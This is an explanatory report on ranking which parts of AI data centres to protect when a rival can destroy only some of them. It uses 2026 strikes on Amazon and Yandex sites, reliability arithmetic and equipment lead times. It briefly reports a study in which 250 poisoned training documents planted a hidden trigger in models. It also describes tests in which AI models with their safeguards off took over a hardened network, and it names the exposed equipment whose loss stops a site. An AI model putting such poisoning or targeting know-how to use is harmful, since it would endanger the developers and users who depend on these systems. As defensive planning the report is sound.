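# How to prioritise the protection of AI infrastructure when a rival can destroy only part of it

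## What the problem is and what an AI data centre is made of

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one large American campus costs $32 billion and uses about as much electricity as the city of Seattle. In 2026 data centres became targets of war. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes data centres as commercial sites that are not equipped against military threats and are extremely costly to secure against physical attack. A developer (a company that builds AI models) or a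 state with many such sites cannot shelter all of them, so it has to decide what to protect first.

How much that decision matters depends on the rival's attack capacity, meaning how many targets, or what share of the infrastructure, the rival can destroy. Suppose a developer has seven sites. One holds 40% of its compute, the calculating capacity of its AI chips, and each of the other six holds 10%. The developer can afford to shelter one site, and for simplicity the shelter always works. Without a shelter, a rival that can destroy two sites will choose the large one and a small one, which together hold half the compute. Sheltering the large site cuts the loss by 30 percentage points, to 20%, while sheltering a small site leaves it at 50% because the rival can still destroy the large site and another small one.

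Money spent on either shelter is wasted if the rival can destroy no sites, or if it can destroy all seven whether or not they are sheltered. The choice of what to protect affects what survives only between these extremes. In this middle case, called partial destruction, an attack leaves some of the infrastructure working because the rival's attack capacity is limited.

Protection can change the upper extreme, where the rival has enough weapons to destroy every site. Suppose the rival has seven weapons, and destroying a site takes one weapon if it is bare and two if it is sheltered. With the sites sheltered, the rival no longer has enough weapons to destroy them all. Because protection can turn a total loss into a partial one, there is reason to consider it even against a rival that appears able to destroy everything.

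### The parts, from the chip outwards

Everything else on the site exists to power and cool the chips. An AI chip is a processor specialised for doing many simple calculations at once. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how a factory prints circuits onto a silicon wafer in hundreds of steps, after which the wafer is cut into individual chips. In the most advanced designs, a further stage called packaging joins the processor to stacks of very fast memory on a shared base. That memory is the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading chips. Buyers want more chips than the makers can supply, so an owner who loses chips has to join a queue for replacements. Some owners cannot even do that. The Council on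 Foreign Relations notes that Russia will struggle to replace the American-designed chips in the data centres that Ukraine hit.

Operators mount the chips in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. According to Epoch AI, one standard rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, around ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data centre. Cables and switches connect the chips inside each rack and the racks to one another, so that tens of thousands of chips can work on one task. The International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that servers use about 60% of a data centre's electricity and networking up to 5%. Networking is more important than its share of electricity suggests, because chips cannot train a large model without exchanging data.

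According to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), electricity usually reaches the racks through a grid connection, transformers, switchgear, batteries and backup generators. A substation on or off the site takes power from the high-voltage lines, and transformers lower the voltage to a level the site can use. Some sites also have their own gas-fired power plants. Switchgear directs the current and cuts off faulty sections. When the supply fails, batteries provide power until the generators start. The generators usually burn diesel, and Epoch AI points out that very large sets can reach the limits in American air-pollution rules within a few hours of running. They are meant for short outages, not the long one that would follow the destruction of a substation.

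Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. An AI rack produces too much heat in too small a space for fans alone to remove, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit. Chillers, which work like large refrigerators, then expel it to the outside air, with or without cooling towers. This last stage has to stand outdoors, so some of the equipment the chips cannot work without is in plain view beside the building.

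Finally, the site stores training data and model weights. Training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Model weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, stored as a file. For the most advanced models, this file runs to terabytes and takes hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and labour to produce, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. It is the only very valuable thing on the site that an owner can copy in full and keep elsewhere.

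### Training a model and running it

The same chips do two kinds of work, and an attack affects each differently. The first is training, which produces the weights. Thousands of chips process the data in step and keep exchanging their results, which makes the group fragile. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, warns that the failure of a single node, one computer in the group, can halt a training run of several weeks. Developers therefore save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained weights from which the run can restart.

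Running a model, called inference, means loading finished weights onto chips and answering users' requests. Most requests are independent of one another, so if a site is lost, another that has the weights and spare chips can take over its requests. Distance hardly matters, because Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about a twentieth of a second to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. If a developer with five equal sites loses one, it loses a fifth of its capacity to serve users, but a training run that was using that site stops altogether. How much of the run survives depends on where the last checkpoint was.

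### Four kinds of harm

Information security usually divides protection into confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody has tampered with the system) and availability (the system works when needed). *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this division to AI: stealing weights breaches confidentiality, planting hidden behaviour in a model breaches integrity, and knocking out a data centre breaches availability. For a defender who expects physical attack, availability is too broad a category. A site that loses power for a day and a site that burns down are both unavailable, but only the second needs new chips. Splitting availability in two gives four harms: destruction, interruption, corruption (a breach of integrity) and theft (a breach of confidentiality).

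Each gives a different ranking of the assets. The table is derived from the properties of the parts, and a particular site could differ from it.

| Harm | What the defender loses | High priority | Low priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The asset itself, until a replacement works | Chips, large transformers | Weights with a safe copy elsewhere |
| Interruption | Use of the site for a time | Power feeds, cooling, network links | Archived training data |
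| Corruption | Trust in what the model does | Weights, training data, control software | Pipes, fuel tanks |
| Theft | Exclusive possession | Weights, secret training methods | Transformers, chillers |

Of all the assets, model weights change priority the most when the threat is theft rather than destruction. They are the easiest asset to preserve against destruction, since a copy in another country is as good as the original. The Gulf strikes showed this for data in general. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Amazon could not restore what customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites, but most customers recovered by using copies held elsewhere. Weights are the top priority for protection against theft because a thief who copies the file has the whole model, and the owner may notice nothing missing. RAND, the American research organisation, calls weights the "crown jewels"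 of an AI developer. Their size offers some protection, because moving terabytes out of a building unnoticed is hard.

Attackers can corrupt models and equipment without going near the site. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents among the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Backups made after the tampering preserve it, so the owner needs an older, clean copy and a way to tell which copies are clean. IAPS warns that attackers could also tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before anyone installs them.

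Unlike a weights file, a power transformer holds no secrets, and thousands of ordinary substations contain one, so a rival would gain nothing by stealing it. But it can't be copied as a file can, and replacements are slow to arrive. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data-centre power systems, finds that waiting times for equipment increasingly constrain new sites, and Modern Power Systems, a trade journal, reports shortages of transformers, gas turbines and advanced chips. A defender who ranked assets by purchase price would put the transformer far below the chips, even though the chips can't run without it.

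The four harms are not equally well documented. There are now documented cases of military attacks destroying data centres and interrupting their operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, since a competent thief leaves few traces and a victim has reasons to keep quiet. A developer that spends its whole security budget on physical protection is assuming that the public record of thefts is complete.

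### Parts that must all work, and parts that can stand in for each other

A ranking also has to account for how the parts depend on one another. Parts are in series when all of them must work for the system to work, and in parallel when any one of them is enough. The Department of the Army's *Reliability/Availability of Electrical & Mechanical Systems* (2007), an American manual for the power and cooling of military command centres, shows how to calculate the system's chance of working. It is the product of the parts' chances of working if they are in series, and one minus the product of their chances of failing if they are in parallel.

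A hypothetical site needs chips, power and cooling, and can run on either of its two power feeds. In an attack, its chips have a 90% chance of surviving, its cooling plant 80% and each feed 70%.

- With a single feed, the site keeps working with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.
- With both feeds, the chance that some power remains is 1 − (0.3 × 0.3), or 91%, and the chance for the site rises to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.91, about 66%.
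- A third feed would bring the site to about 70%. A second cooling plant in its place, as good as the first, would bring it to about 79%.

So the next unit of protection helps most where the site still depends on a single weak part, and adding another backup to a part that already has one helps less.

The arithmetic assumes that the parts fail independently, but in an attack they often will not. Two power feeds that run through the same substation can fail together, in which case the second adds little. A rival also chooses its targets, so it helps to count the fewest hits that would stop the site. Cutting the power takes two hits, one for each feed, but destroying the only cooling plant takes one. The second feed therefore does not raise the minimum above one, and neither would a third.

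Commercial data centres have plenty of redundancy, meaning extra equipment that keeps the system running when something fails, but their designers planned it around breakdowns and maintenance. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, by the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, explains the usual notation with a site that needs ten transformers. "N+1" means buying eleven, and "2N" means buying twenty. Large sites typically have N+1 for transformers and generators. One spare is sensible when transformers break down one at a time, but an attack that destroys two leaves the site one short, and it may destroy more if all eleven stand in the same yard.

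The same reasoning shows why the weights are hard to protect, because extra copies make the model less likely to be lost but more likely to be stolen. The copies are in parallel for survival, since one surviving copy is enough, but in series for secrecy, since every copy has to stay safe. For illustration, if each copy independently had a 30% chance of being destroyed and a 2% chance of being stolen, going from one copy to three would cut the chance of losing the model from 30% to under 3%, but raise the chance of theft from 2% to nearly 6%. Whether the extra copies are worthwhile depends on how much worse a theft would be than a loss, which has to be judged separately.

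### The order of the work

Each decision in protecting AI infrastructure depends on an earlier one. The defender first estimates what the rival can destroy, because that determines whether a ranking is worth making. It then lists the assets, with what each depends on and how long each takes to replace, and ranks them by how much harm their loss would do. Allocating protection is a separate step after ranking, because a rival who sees that the top assets are well guarded can attack lower-ranked ones instead. Choosing between concrete, spare parts, extra copies and concealment makes sense only after that. The last step is to decide which of these duties and costs fall to the developer and which to the state.

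## Estimating what a rival could destroy

A planner cannot do much with the statement that a rival might attack. To turn it into an attack capacity, the planner has to settle how the rival would attack, how many sites it could hit, whether it could do so again, and how much warning there would be. For drones and missiles, a first estimate is simple arithmetic:

sites stopped = weapons aimed at data centres × share that get through ÷ hits needed to stop a site

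Suppose a rival aims 40 drones at a developer's sites, a quarter of them get past the air defences, and two hits stop a site. The ten drones that arrive can stop five sites. If only an eighth get through, the five that arrive can stop two.

The number of weapons aimed at data centres is the hardest of these inputs to estimate, because it depends on the rival's goals as well as its arsenal. In 2026 Iran also attacked American military bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East, according to the Modern War Institute at the West Point military academy. A Reuters report, *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026), describes Russia and Ukraine attacking refineries, ports and warehouses as well as data centres. The whole arsenal is therefore only an upper limit on the number of weapons aimed at data centres. But a rival can change its targets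 much faster than a defender can build shelters, so a low estimate based on its past attacks could soon be wrong.

If the rival can keep attacking, how quickly the defender repairs sites matters as much as the rival's weapons. If the rival disables one site a month, six will be out of action at once by the sixth month when each takes six months to repair, but only one at a time when each takes a month.

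### Four means of attack

The number and range of a rival's drones and missiles, along with the defender's air defences, limit what equipment the rival can destroy. A few hits may be enough to stop a site. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that hits on the exposed cooling units or generators can take a site offline without touching the servers.

Cyber sabotage has no comparable limit on the number of sites it can hit. Sites that run the same control software have the same flaws, so a single method could stop several of them on the same day. But owners can often restore the software from a clean copy within days, unless the attack has also damaged machinery, and attackers cannot reuse a flaw once defenders have fixed it. A planner would normally assume that cyber sabotage interrupts many sites briefly, and treat lasting damage as a separate, less likely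 case.

AI has made cyberattacks cheaper. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from a simulated company network with strong defences. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, took control of the network's most sensitive part in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168 per success, and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra, at $429.

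The test conditions favoured the attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

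At these prices, money hardly limits how often a rival can try. The rival must still get into the network and evade the people monitoring it, and the test measured neither. It also didn't measure physical damage, since controlling a company network is closer to what a rival needs to steal model weights than to what it needs to sabotage chillers. An earlier test by the same institute came closer to measuring sabotage. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, the kind of software that runs physical equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

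Insiders are people with legitimate access, such as employees and contractors. Most of them could harm only the site where they work, but an administrator with remote access might be able to stop every site the company has. The 2026 attacks on data centres all came from the air, so they don't show how often insiders attack. Instead of counting weapons, the planner can count how many people could stop a site without help, and how many of those could stop more than one. If anyone could stop more than one, a single recruited insider may have a larger attack capacity than a squadron of drones.

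*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how one state could weaken another's AI by targeting its chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, through air strikes or indirect means such as economic coercion. Its model is qualitative, so it helps a planner list threats but not quantify them. Interference with supply destroys nothing by itself, and it acts slowly, but it affects all of a defender's sites together. It does the most harm when combined with another means of attack, because it lengthens every repair. A defender who expects both air strikes and an export ban should therefore use the longer repair time in the calculation above.

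### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

The Gulf attacks are a useful check on these estimates because Amazon described the damage in some detail. On 1 March 2026, the day after American and Israeli strikes on Iran began the war, objects struck an Amazon data centre in the UAE and started a fire. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* quotes a notice in which Amazon said the fire department had shut off both the mains power and the generators while it fought the fire, so the backup generators could not keep the site running.

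Amazon later said that drones had directly struck two of its sites in the UAE, and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Chan's *Iran's revenge* (2026) reports that the company listed structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires.

Amazon had designed its cloud to withstand the loss of a site. It groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three "availability zones" that are physically separate but, Chan writes, within 100 kilometres of one another. This separation protects against a fire or a local flood, but a country that can hit one zone with a drone can probably reach the others too. In the UAE, the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones. The third kept running, but some of its services suffered because they depended on the other two, according to the copy of Amazon's notice in Pingoru's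 *Amazon Web Services incident*.

The Bahrain region failed more slowly. After the damage to the first zone in March, Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most did. In April a disruption to a second zone took the whole region offline. Amazon explained that the damage exceeded what its services "are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

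Recovery has taken far longer than the first reports suggested. On 3 March Amazon said it was making progress at the UAE sites. Six months later, MongoDB's notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) still listed the database company's Bahrain systems, which run on computers rented from Amazon, as out of action and impossible to move or restore from backup. On 15 September Amazon gave up on restoring anything stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Work on the other two UAE zones was continuing, and Amazon promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. A planner using this case should therefore assume that repairs take more than six months, and cannot yet set an upper limit.

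Oracle's case in Dubai is much less certain. On 2 April Iranian media said that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had targeted an Oracle data centre there. ABP Live's *Did Iran Target Oracle’s Dubai Data Center?* (2026) reports that the Dubai authorities called this fake news and denied that anyone had attempted an attack. Two days later the same authorities confirmed that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building, injuring nobody, according to Business Standard's *Debris from aerial interception hits Oracle building in Dubai Internet City* (2026). The Modern War Institute lists an Oracle data centre as damaged in an attack. Iran had an interest in claiming a success and Dubai in denying one, so neither account settles the matter. A cautious estimate would count the case as a threat against a named company and as evidence that debris from interceptions can hit buildings,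 but not as a destroyed data centre.

### Russia, Ukraine and the Yandex sites

In September Russia began to concentrate on Ukraine's data centres. A strike on 23 September damaged a site in Kyiv and disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026). Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that the operator Datagroup kept all its services running from backup sites after an attack on 25 September. But Cosmonova, which Russia hit the next day, had to shut down its data centre, and several television channels went off the air.

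Ukraine answered in October with drone strikes on three of the five data centres run by Yandex, the Russian internet company. The drones hit Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir on 11 October. Sasovo and Vladimir stopped completely and Kaluga lost several modules, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). Payments, taxis and food deliveries failed, as did the websites of many companies that rent Yandex's computers. Ukraine then hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, and one belonging to the social media company VK. VK said its services stayed up, but users reported disruptions, according to The Kyiv Independent.

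Yandex recovered faster than Amazon. According to Kommersant, its key cloud services returned on 23 October and the disruption ended on 18 November. Its engineers explained in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) that the company opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. Yandex recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The other 2.84% was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform.

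It is harder to establish whether Yandex's AI chips survived. Yandex has trained its language model, YandexGPT, on its three supercomputers, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir, which are built around Nvidia's A100 chips. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* cites a report that all three may have been disabled, but Yandex had not disclosed their condition. If the chips are lost, Western sanctions will slow their replacement. This is the combination of air strikes and supply pressure described above, so Yandex's quick return to service is a poor guide to how long its AI training would take to recover.

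### How far these cases carry over

All of these attacks were partial. Even the most concentrated of them left Yandex with two untouched sites and part of a third. Ukraine may have been able to hit more than three sites in four days, because a count of successful strikes shows only the minimum a rival could do. It doesn't show whether the rival lacked the weapons to do more or preferred other targets. The count also makes a rival look more effective than it was, because drones that air defences shot down on their way to a data centre rarely make the news. Without knowing how many were shot down, a planner can't work out what share got through.

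Damage spread well beyond the point of impact. In the Gulf it spread through fire, water and the loss of power, and then through software to a zone that no drone had hit. In Russia it reached companies whose only connection to the target was a hosting contract. An attack can therefore stop more sites than it hits. A planner who has assumed that stopping a site takes two hits should also run the estimate with one.

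Customers with copies elsewhere mostly recovered, but a backup with the same provider was not always enough. The founder of a Russian dating app told Reuters that the company could not reach its backup because that was also in Yandex's cloud. Yandex reported no losses among customers who had used its backup tools, so those copies seem to have survived, but a backup that can't be reached is little help to a business that needs its data the same week.

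None of the sites was training a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day). Yandex comes closest, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China in AI. The recoveries involved websites, payments and stored files, which are far easier to move to another site than a training run. The harm to a frontier developer could therefore well be greater than any seen in 2026.

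Data centres also differ in size. The Council puts the historical average at about 100,000 square feet, while the planners of the Stargate campus in the UAE first imagined ten square miles. A campus that large is easier to hit, but one drone would damage a smaller share of it, unless it hit equipment that the whole campus depended on. A frontier developer therefore can't assume that its own site would take the same number of hits to stop as a site in the Gulf.

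### How much warning there was

Amazon had one day between the start of the war and the first strike. Yandex had about two weeks between the Russian attack of 23 September and the first strike on it. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has said that his country always responds in a "mirror-like fashion". Once the attacks had begun, the gaps between them were one day and then two. In Bahrain, the second zone failed about a month after the first, and most of Amazon's customers left during that time.

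Within a day, a defender can send users' requests to another site and perhaps copy the files that matter most. Within a month, it can also move customers, but obtaining a large transformer takes longer. It makes sense to sort protective measures by how long they take and to have the slow ones in place before any sign of an attack. The fast ones can wait for a trigger agreed in advance, such as the outbreak of a war within range or a strike by the defender's side on the rival's data centres. Public threats are weaker triggers. For example, the Modern War Institute reports that Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets, which was too many to show where the next strike would fall.

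### Testing a plan against several attack capacities

Because these inputs are so uncertain, it is better to test the plan against several estimates of attack capacity than to rely on one, which would give false confidence. Yandex has begun to work this way. According to UA.News, a source familiar with the company's systems told the Russian outlet The Bell that losing one data centre need not be critical, losing two causes serious problems, and losing three could endanger its core services. Since October, Yandex's taxi business has prepared three ways of operating, depending on how much computing capacity is left. In the most restricted one, the aim is only to find a driver and pass on the order.

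The record suggests at least four cases for a developer within reach of a hostile state: a single hit, the loss of more than half the developer's sites within a week, a campaign lasting months, and a software attack that interrupts every site for a few days. Planners can compare the first three by the number of hits.

The developer in the earlier example has one site holding 40% of its compute and six holding 10% each. This time no shelter is perfect, and one hit destroys any unsheltered site. For the same money, the developer can build either a heavy shelter at the large site, which would then take three hits to destroy, or light shelters at all six small sites, which would then take two hits each. The rival chooses its targets to destroy as much compute as possible.

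| Hits the rival can land | Loss with no shelters | Loss with the large site sheltered | Loss with the small sites sheltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

A planner who was sure the rival could land two hits would shelter the large site, while one who was sure of nine would shelter the small ones. Either would be 20 percentage points worse off if the other's estimate proved right.

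The planner can also use the table without knowing precise probabilities. If two hits and nine hits are the only serious possibilities, sheltering the large site gives the lower expected loss as long as two hits are more likely than nine. The planner doesn't need to know whether the chance of nine is 10% or 30%. The exception is a developer for whom the last 20% of its compute is worth much more than any other 20%, for instance because it keeps an essential service running. That developer might shelter the small sites even if it thought nine hits were unlikely.

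## Listing the assets and how long each takes to replace

A defender who can protect only part of a site should start with the function that has to survive an attack and list what it needs. An inventory that starts with the equipment soon becomes unmanageable, because every pump and cable is there for a reason.

### What has to survive

The developer in the earlier example has one large site, holding 40% of its compute, and six small ones. Suppose it trains models at the large site and serves users from the small ones.

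If the aim is to train the next model on time, most of the assets on the list are at the large site: the chips, the network that joins them, the power and cooling, the training data, the latest checkpoint and the engineers who know how to restart a broken run. The six small sites hardly appear, even though together they have more chips than the large one, because chips spread across six sites can't easily train one model.

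If the aim is to keep serving users, the developer could carry on without the large site. It needs the finished weights, the small sites, the links between them and the software that sends each request to a working site, but not the training data. The list also depends on which users matter. A hospital service that reads scans might need only 2% of the compute but could not be down for more than an hour, while ordinary subscribers use most of the compute and could put up with a slower model for a week. Military users may depend on the same sites as everybody else. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* points out that the Pentagon's cloud and command networks use the same commercial power supplies and servers as industry.

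A developer that only wants to be able to rebuild after a war can give up most of its running equipment. It needs copies of its weights, data and code, the people who understand them, and a place in the suppliers' queues, so an unfilled order for a power transformer may be worth more to it than a working chiller.

### The Pentagon's procedure

The US military has a formal method for working from missions to assets. Under the Department of Defense's *Mission Assurance Construct* (Instruction 3020.45, issued in 2018 and last amended in 2022), the people responsible for a mission break it down into tasks, and the tasks into essential capabilities. For each capability they write a standard (what the mission needs, and how much of it) and the conditions (where, when and for whom). The organisations that supply the capability then look for the assets behind it. An asset can be a building, a server,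 a piece of information or a person, and it can belong to a private company or a foreign owner.

For the hospital service, the mission is to keep diagnosis going and the task is to read scans. The capability might be to run one particular model on 2% of the developer's compute, with no break longer than an hour. Writing this standard down shows the developer how little equipment would be enough, whereas writing "keep the service running" would lead it to try to protect all seven sites.

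The instruction then picks out "task critical assets", whose loss would make the mission fail or severely degrade it. An asset qualifies in any of four situations, to which the AI examples here are additions:

- Nothing else can do the job to the required standard, as with a site's only substation.
- Several assets have to work together, and losing any one of them stops or badly degrades the whole. The instruction's example is four locomotives that can move the required cargo only as a group, which it records as a single asset. A training cluster with its network and cooling would count in the same way.
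- A substitute exists, but another essential part of the same mission is already using it. A backup site that is full of other users' work is an example.
- A substitute exists, but nobody has tested it. Until somebody does, the original stays on the list.

The rules on busy and untested substitutes are the most useful for an AI developer. Because chips are scarce, few owners leave them idle, so a backup site will usually be busy when it is needed. The developer has to decide in advance whose work will stop to make room.

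Critical assets fall into tiers. Losing a Tier 1 asset makes the mission fail, and losing a Tier 2 asset degrades it. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff nominates a shorter list of critical assets whose loss could cripple several strategic missions at once, and the defence secretary approves it. The department wants this list to be as short as possible. For each critical asset, the people responsible for the mission must write down what would take it off the list or lower its tier, such as a second communications route in a different place or supplies for another 30 days. They repeat the exercise every three years and recheck the critical assets every year. A developer whose largest site changes from year to year would have to do it more often.

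None of the four situations accounts for replacement time. An untested backup and a transformer with no spare both qualify, although a week's rehearsal might fix the backup, while losing the transformer could stop a site for years. An older American military handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/12*, does grade assets by replacement time. Its scale runs from 0, for anything the user can replace within five days, to 4, for anything that takes more than 180 days, with a 5 for assets that nobody can replace or that would do wide harm if someone else obtained them. The scale is too coarse for AI equipment, because chips that take seven months to replace and a gas turbine that takes five years both score 4. A defender should record the number of months instead.

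### Why the delivery time is only part of the answer

Replacement time runs from the loss of an asset until an equivalent one is working. Suppliers and surveys usually give only the lead time from order to delivery. This is shorter because it leaves out the time the owner needs to make the site safe, find out what is broken, place the order, and install and test what arrives.

However, the waits for different parts mostly overlap. Suppose an attack destroys a site's chips, which take 9 months to arrive, its building, which takes 24 months to rebuild, and its main transformer, which takes 30 months to arrive. If the owner starts replacing everything at once, the site is out for a little over 30 months rather than 63. Halving the wait for chips would not shorten the outage.

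Published lead times also reflect peacetime conditions. An attack that destroys ten transformers adds ten orders to an already long queue, but a government might shorten the wait by moving those orders to the front. A lead time is therefore a middle estimate of the wait after an attack. Most of the figures for power equipment below are American.

### Chips, memory and packaging

Chips are the most expensive part of the site, but they are among the quicker parts to replace. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, which relies on supply-chain sources in the Taiwanese press, reports a wait of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of Nvidia's B300 chip and 14 to 26 weeks for the GB300, which combines an AI chip with a general-purpose processor. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in December that customers could have the company's newest racks running within a month,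 according to the Taiwanese news report *輝達載板需求看五年以上* (聯合新聞網, 2026). Her figure is a seller's, and it presumably assumes that a building with power and cooling is ready.

A developer that lost a whole campus would probably wait longer, because it would need tens of thousands of chips at once. It could rent chips instead, but this would be expensive. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips have agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. The developer could also use Google's chips, but it would first have to adapt any software written for Nvidia's.

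High-bandwidth memory (the fast memory stacked beside the processor) and advanced packaging are two of the tightest bottlenecks in chip production. Data-centre owners buy both as part of the finished chip, so neither adds a separate wait, but both limit how quickly chipmakers can raise output after an attack. SK Hynix, which supplies this memory to Nvidia, expects the shortage to last through 2030 and has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung has already allocated all of its 2027 output of HBM4, a recent generation of the memory (CNews, 2026, *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*). A new buyer would have to wait until 2028 or persuade an existing customer to give up a share.

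Packaging capacity is growing faster. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* cites industry estimates that TSMC's capacity will rise from about 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 227,000 in 2027. But the machines for new packaging lines can take eight months to arrive, and Nvidia's current Blackwell chips reportedly need three to four times as long in testing as Hopper did. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reports that Nvidia is also reserving capacity at nearly every stage of production through 2028. If a defender tried to replace lost Nvidia chips with a smaller designer's, that designer would therefore be behind Nvidia in the queue.

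These waits apply only where the United States permits the sale. Observer notes that Nvidia's latest revenue forecast assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China. American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 require licences to deliver certain advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Andy Chen's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Deliveries to Four Southeast Asian Countries*. The same rules partly close the obvious workaround by stopping overseas data centres from renting large amounts of compute to some customers.

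Some chips do get past the controls. *Nvidia GB300 NVL72 據報現身上海 出口管制成效再受質疑* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found loan documents listing an Nvidia rack in a Shanghai data centre. Racks of that type need an American licence to go to China, and the documents don't show how this one got there or whether anyone had a licence. But the rack holds only 72 chips, and a state that had lost 100,000 chips would need about 1,400 such racks to replace them. A state under export controls may therefore be unable to replace its chips in any realistic time. Russia would be in roughly that position if it lost the chips at Yandex's sites.

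### Transformers, switchgear and turbines

Large power transformers take between two and four years to replace. Trapnell (2026), in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock*, cites a Johns Hopkins University study that found lead times had risen from about six months to more than two years since 2022. A 2025 survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie found average lead times of 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the step-up transformers that connect power plants to the grid, according to the National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Balaraman, in *Les compagnies d'électricité américaines se démènent pour s'approvisionner en matériel*, reports that by early 2026 step-up transformers were taking more than 160 weeks and a Californian utility was waiting more than three years for large substation transformers. Analysts at PwC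 give the longest figure, up to four years for high-capacity units, according to pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026).

Planners can reasonably assume that replacing a site's main transformer takes 30 months (about 130 weeks), or 48 months in a bad case. Smaller transformers should be easier to find. Wood Mackenzie estimated that American supply in 2025 fell short of demand by about 30% for power transformers and 10% for the distribution transformers used at lower voltages.

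Makers usually build each large transformer to order, so one customer's unit may not suit another. They also depend on a few suppliers. Only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores, according to the National Law Review, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute puts China's share of world production above 70%. Repairs can also be slow. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports two-year lead times for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's casing. A transformer that survives a nearby explosion with broken bushings could therefore be out of action for almost as long as one that burned.

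The queue includes electricity companies, power plants and other data centres. The Johns Hopkins researchers expect data centres to cause up to two-thirds of the coming American shortage of grid equipment. In Europe, 27 grid operators plan to add 2,820 power transformers by 2035, according to Chen Li's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*. Some buyers refurbish old units while they wait, and others pay for a slot in a factory's schedule before choosing a site. The Californian utility told Reuters that foreign suppliers generally quoted shorter waits and lower prices than American ones.

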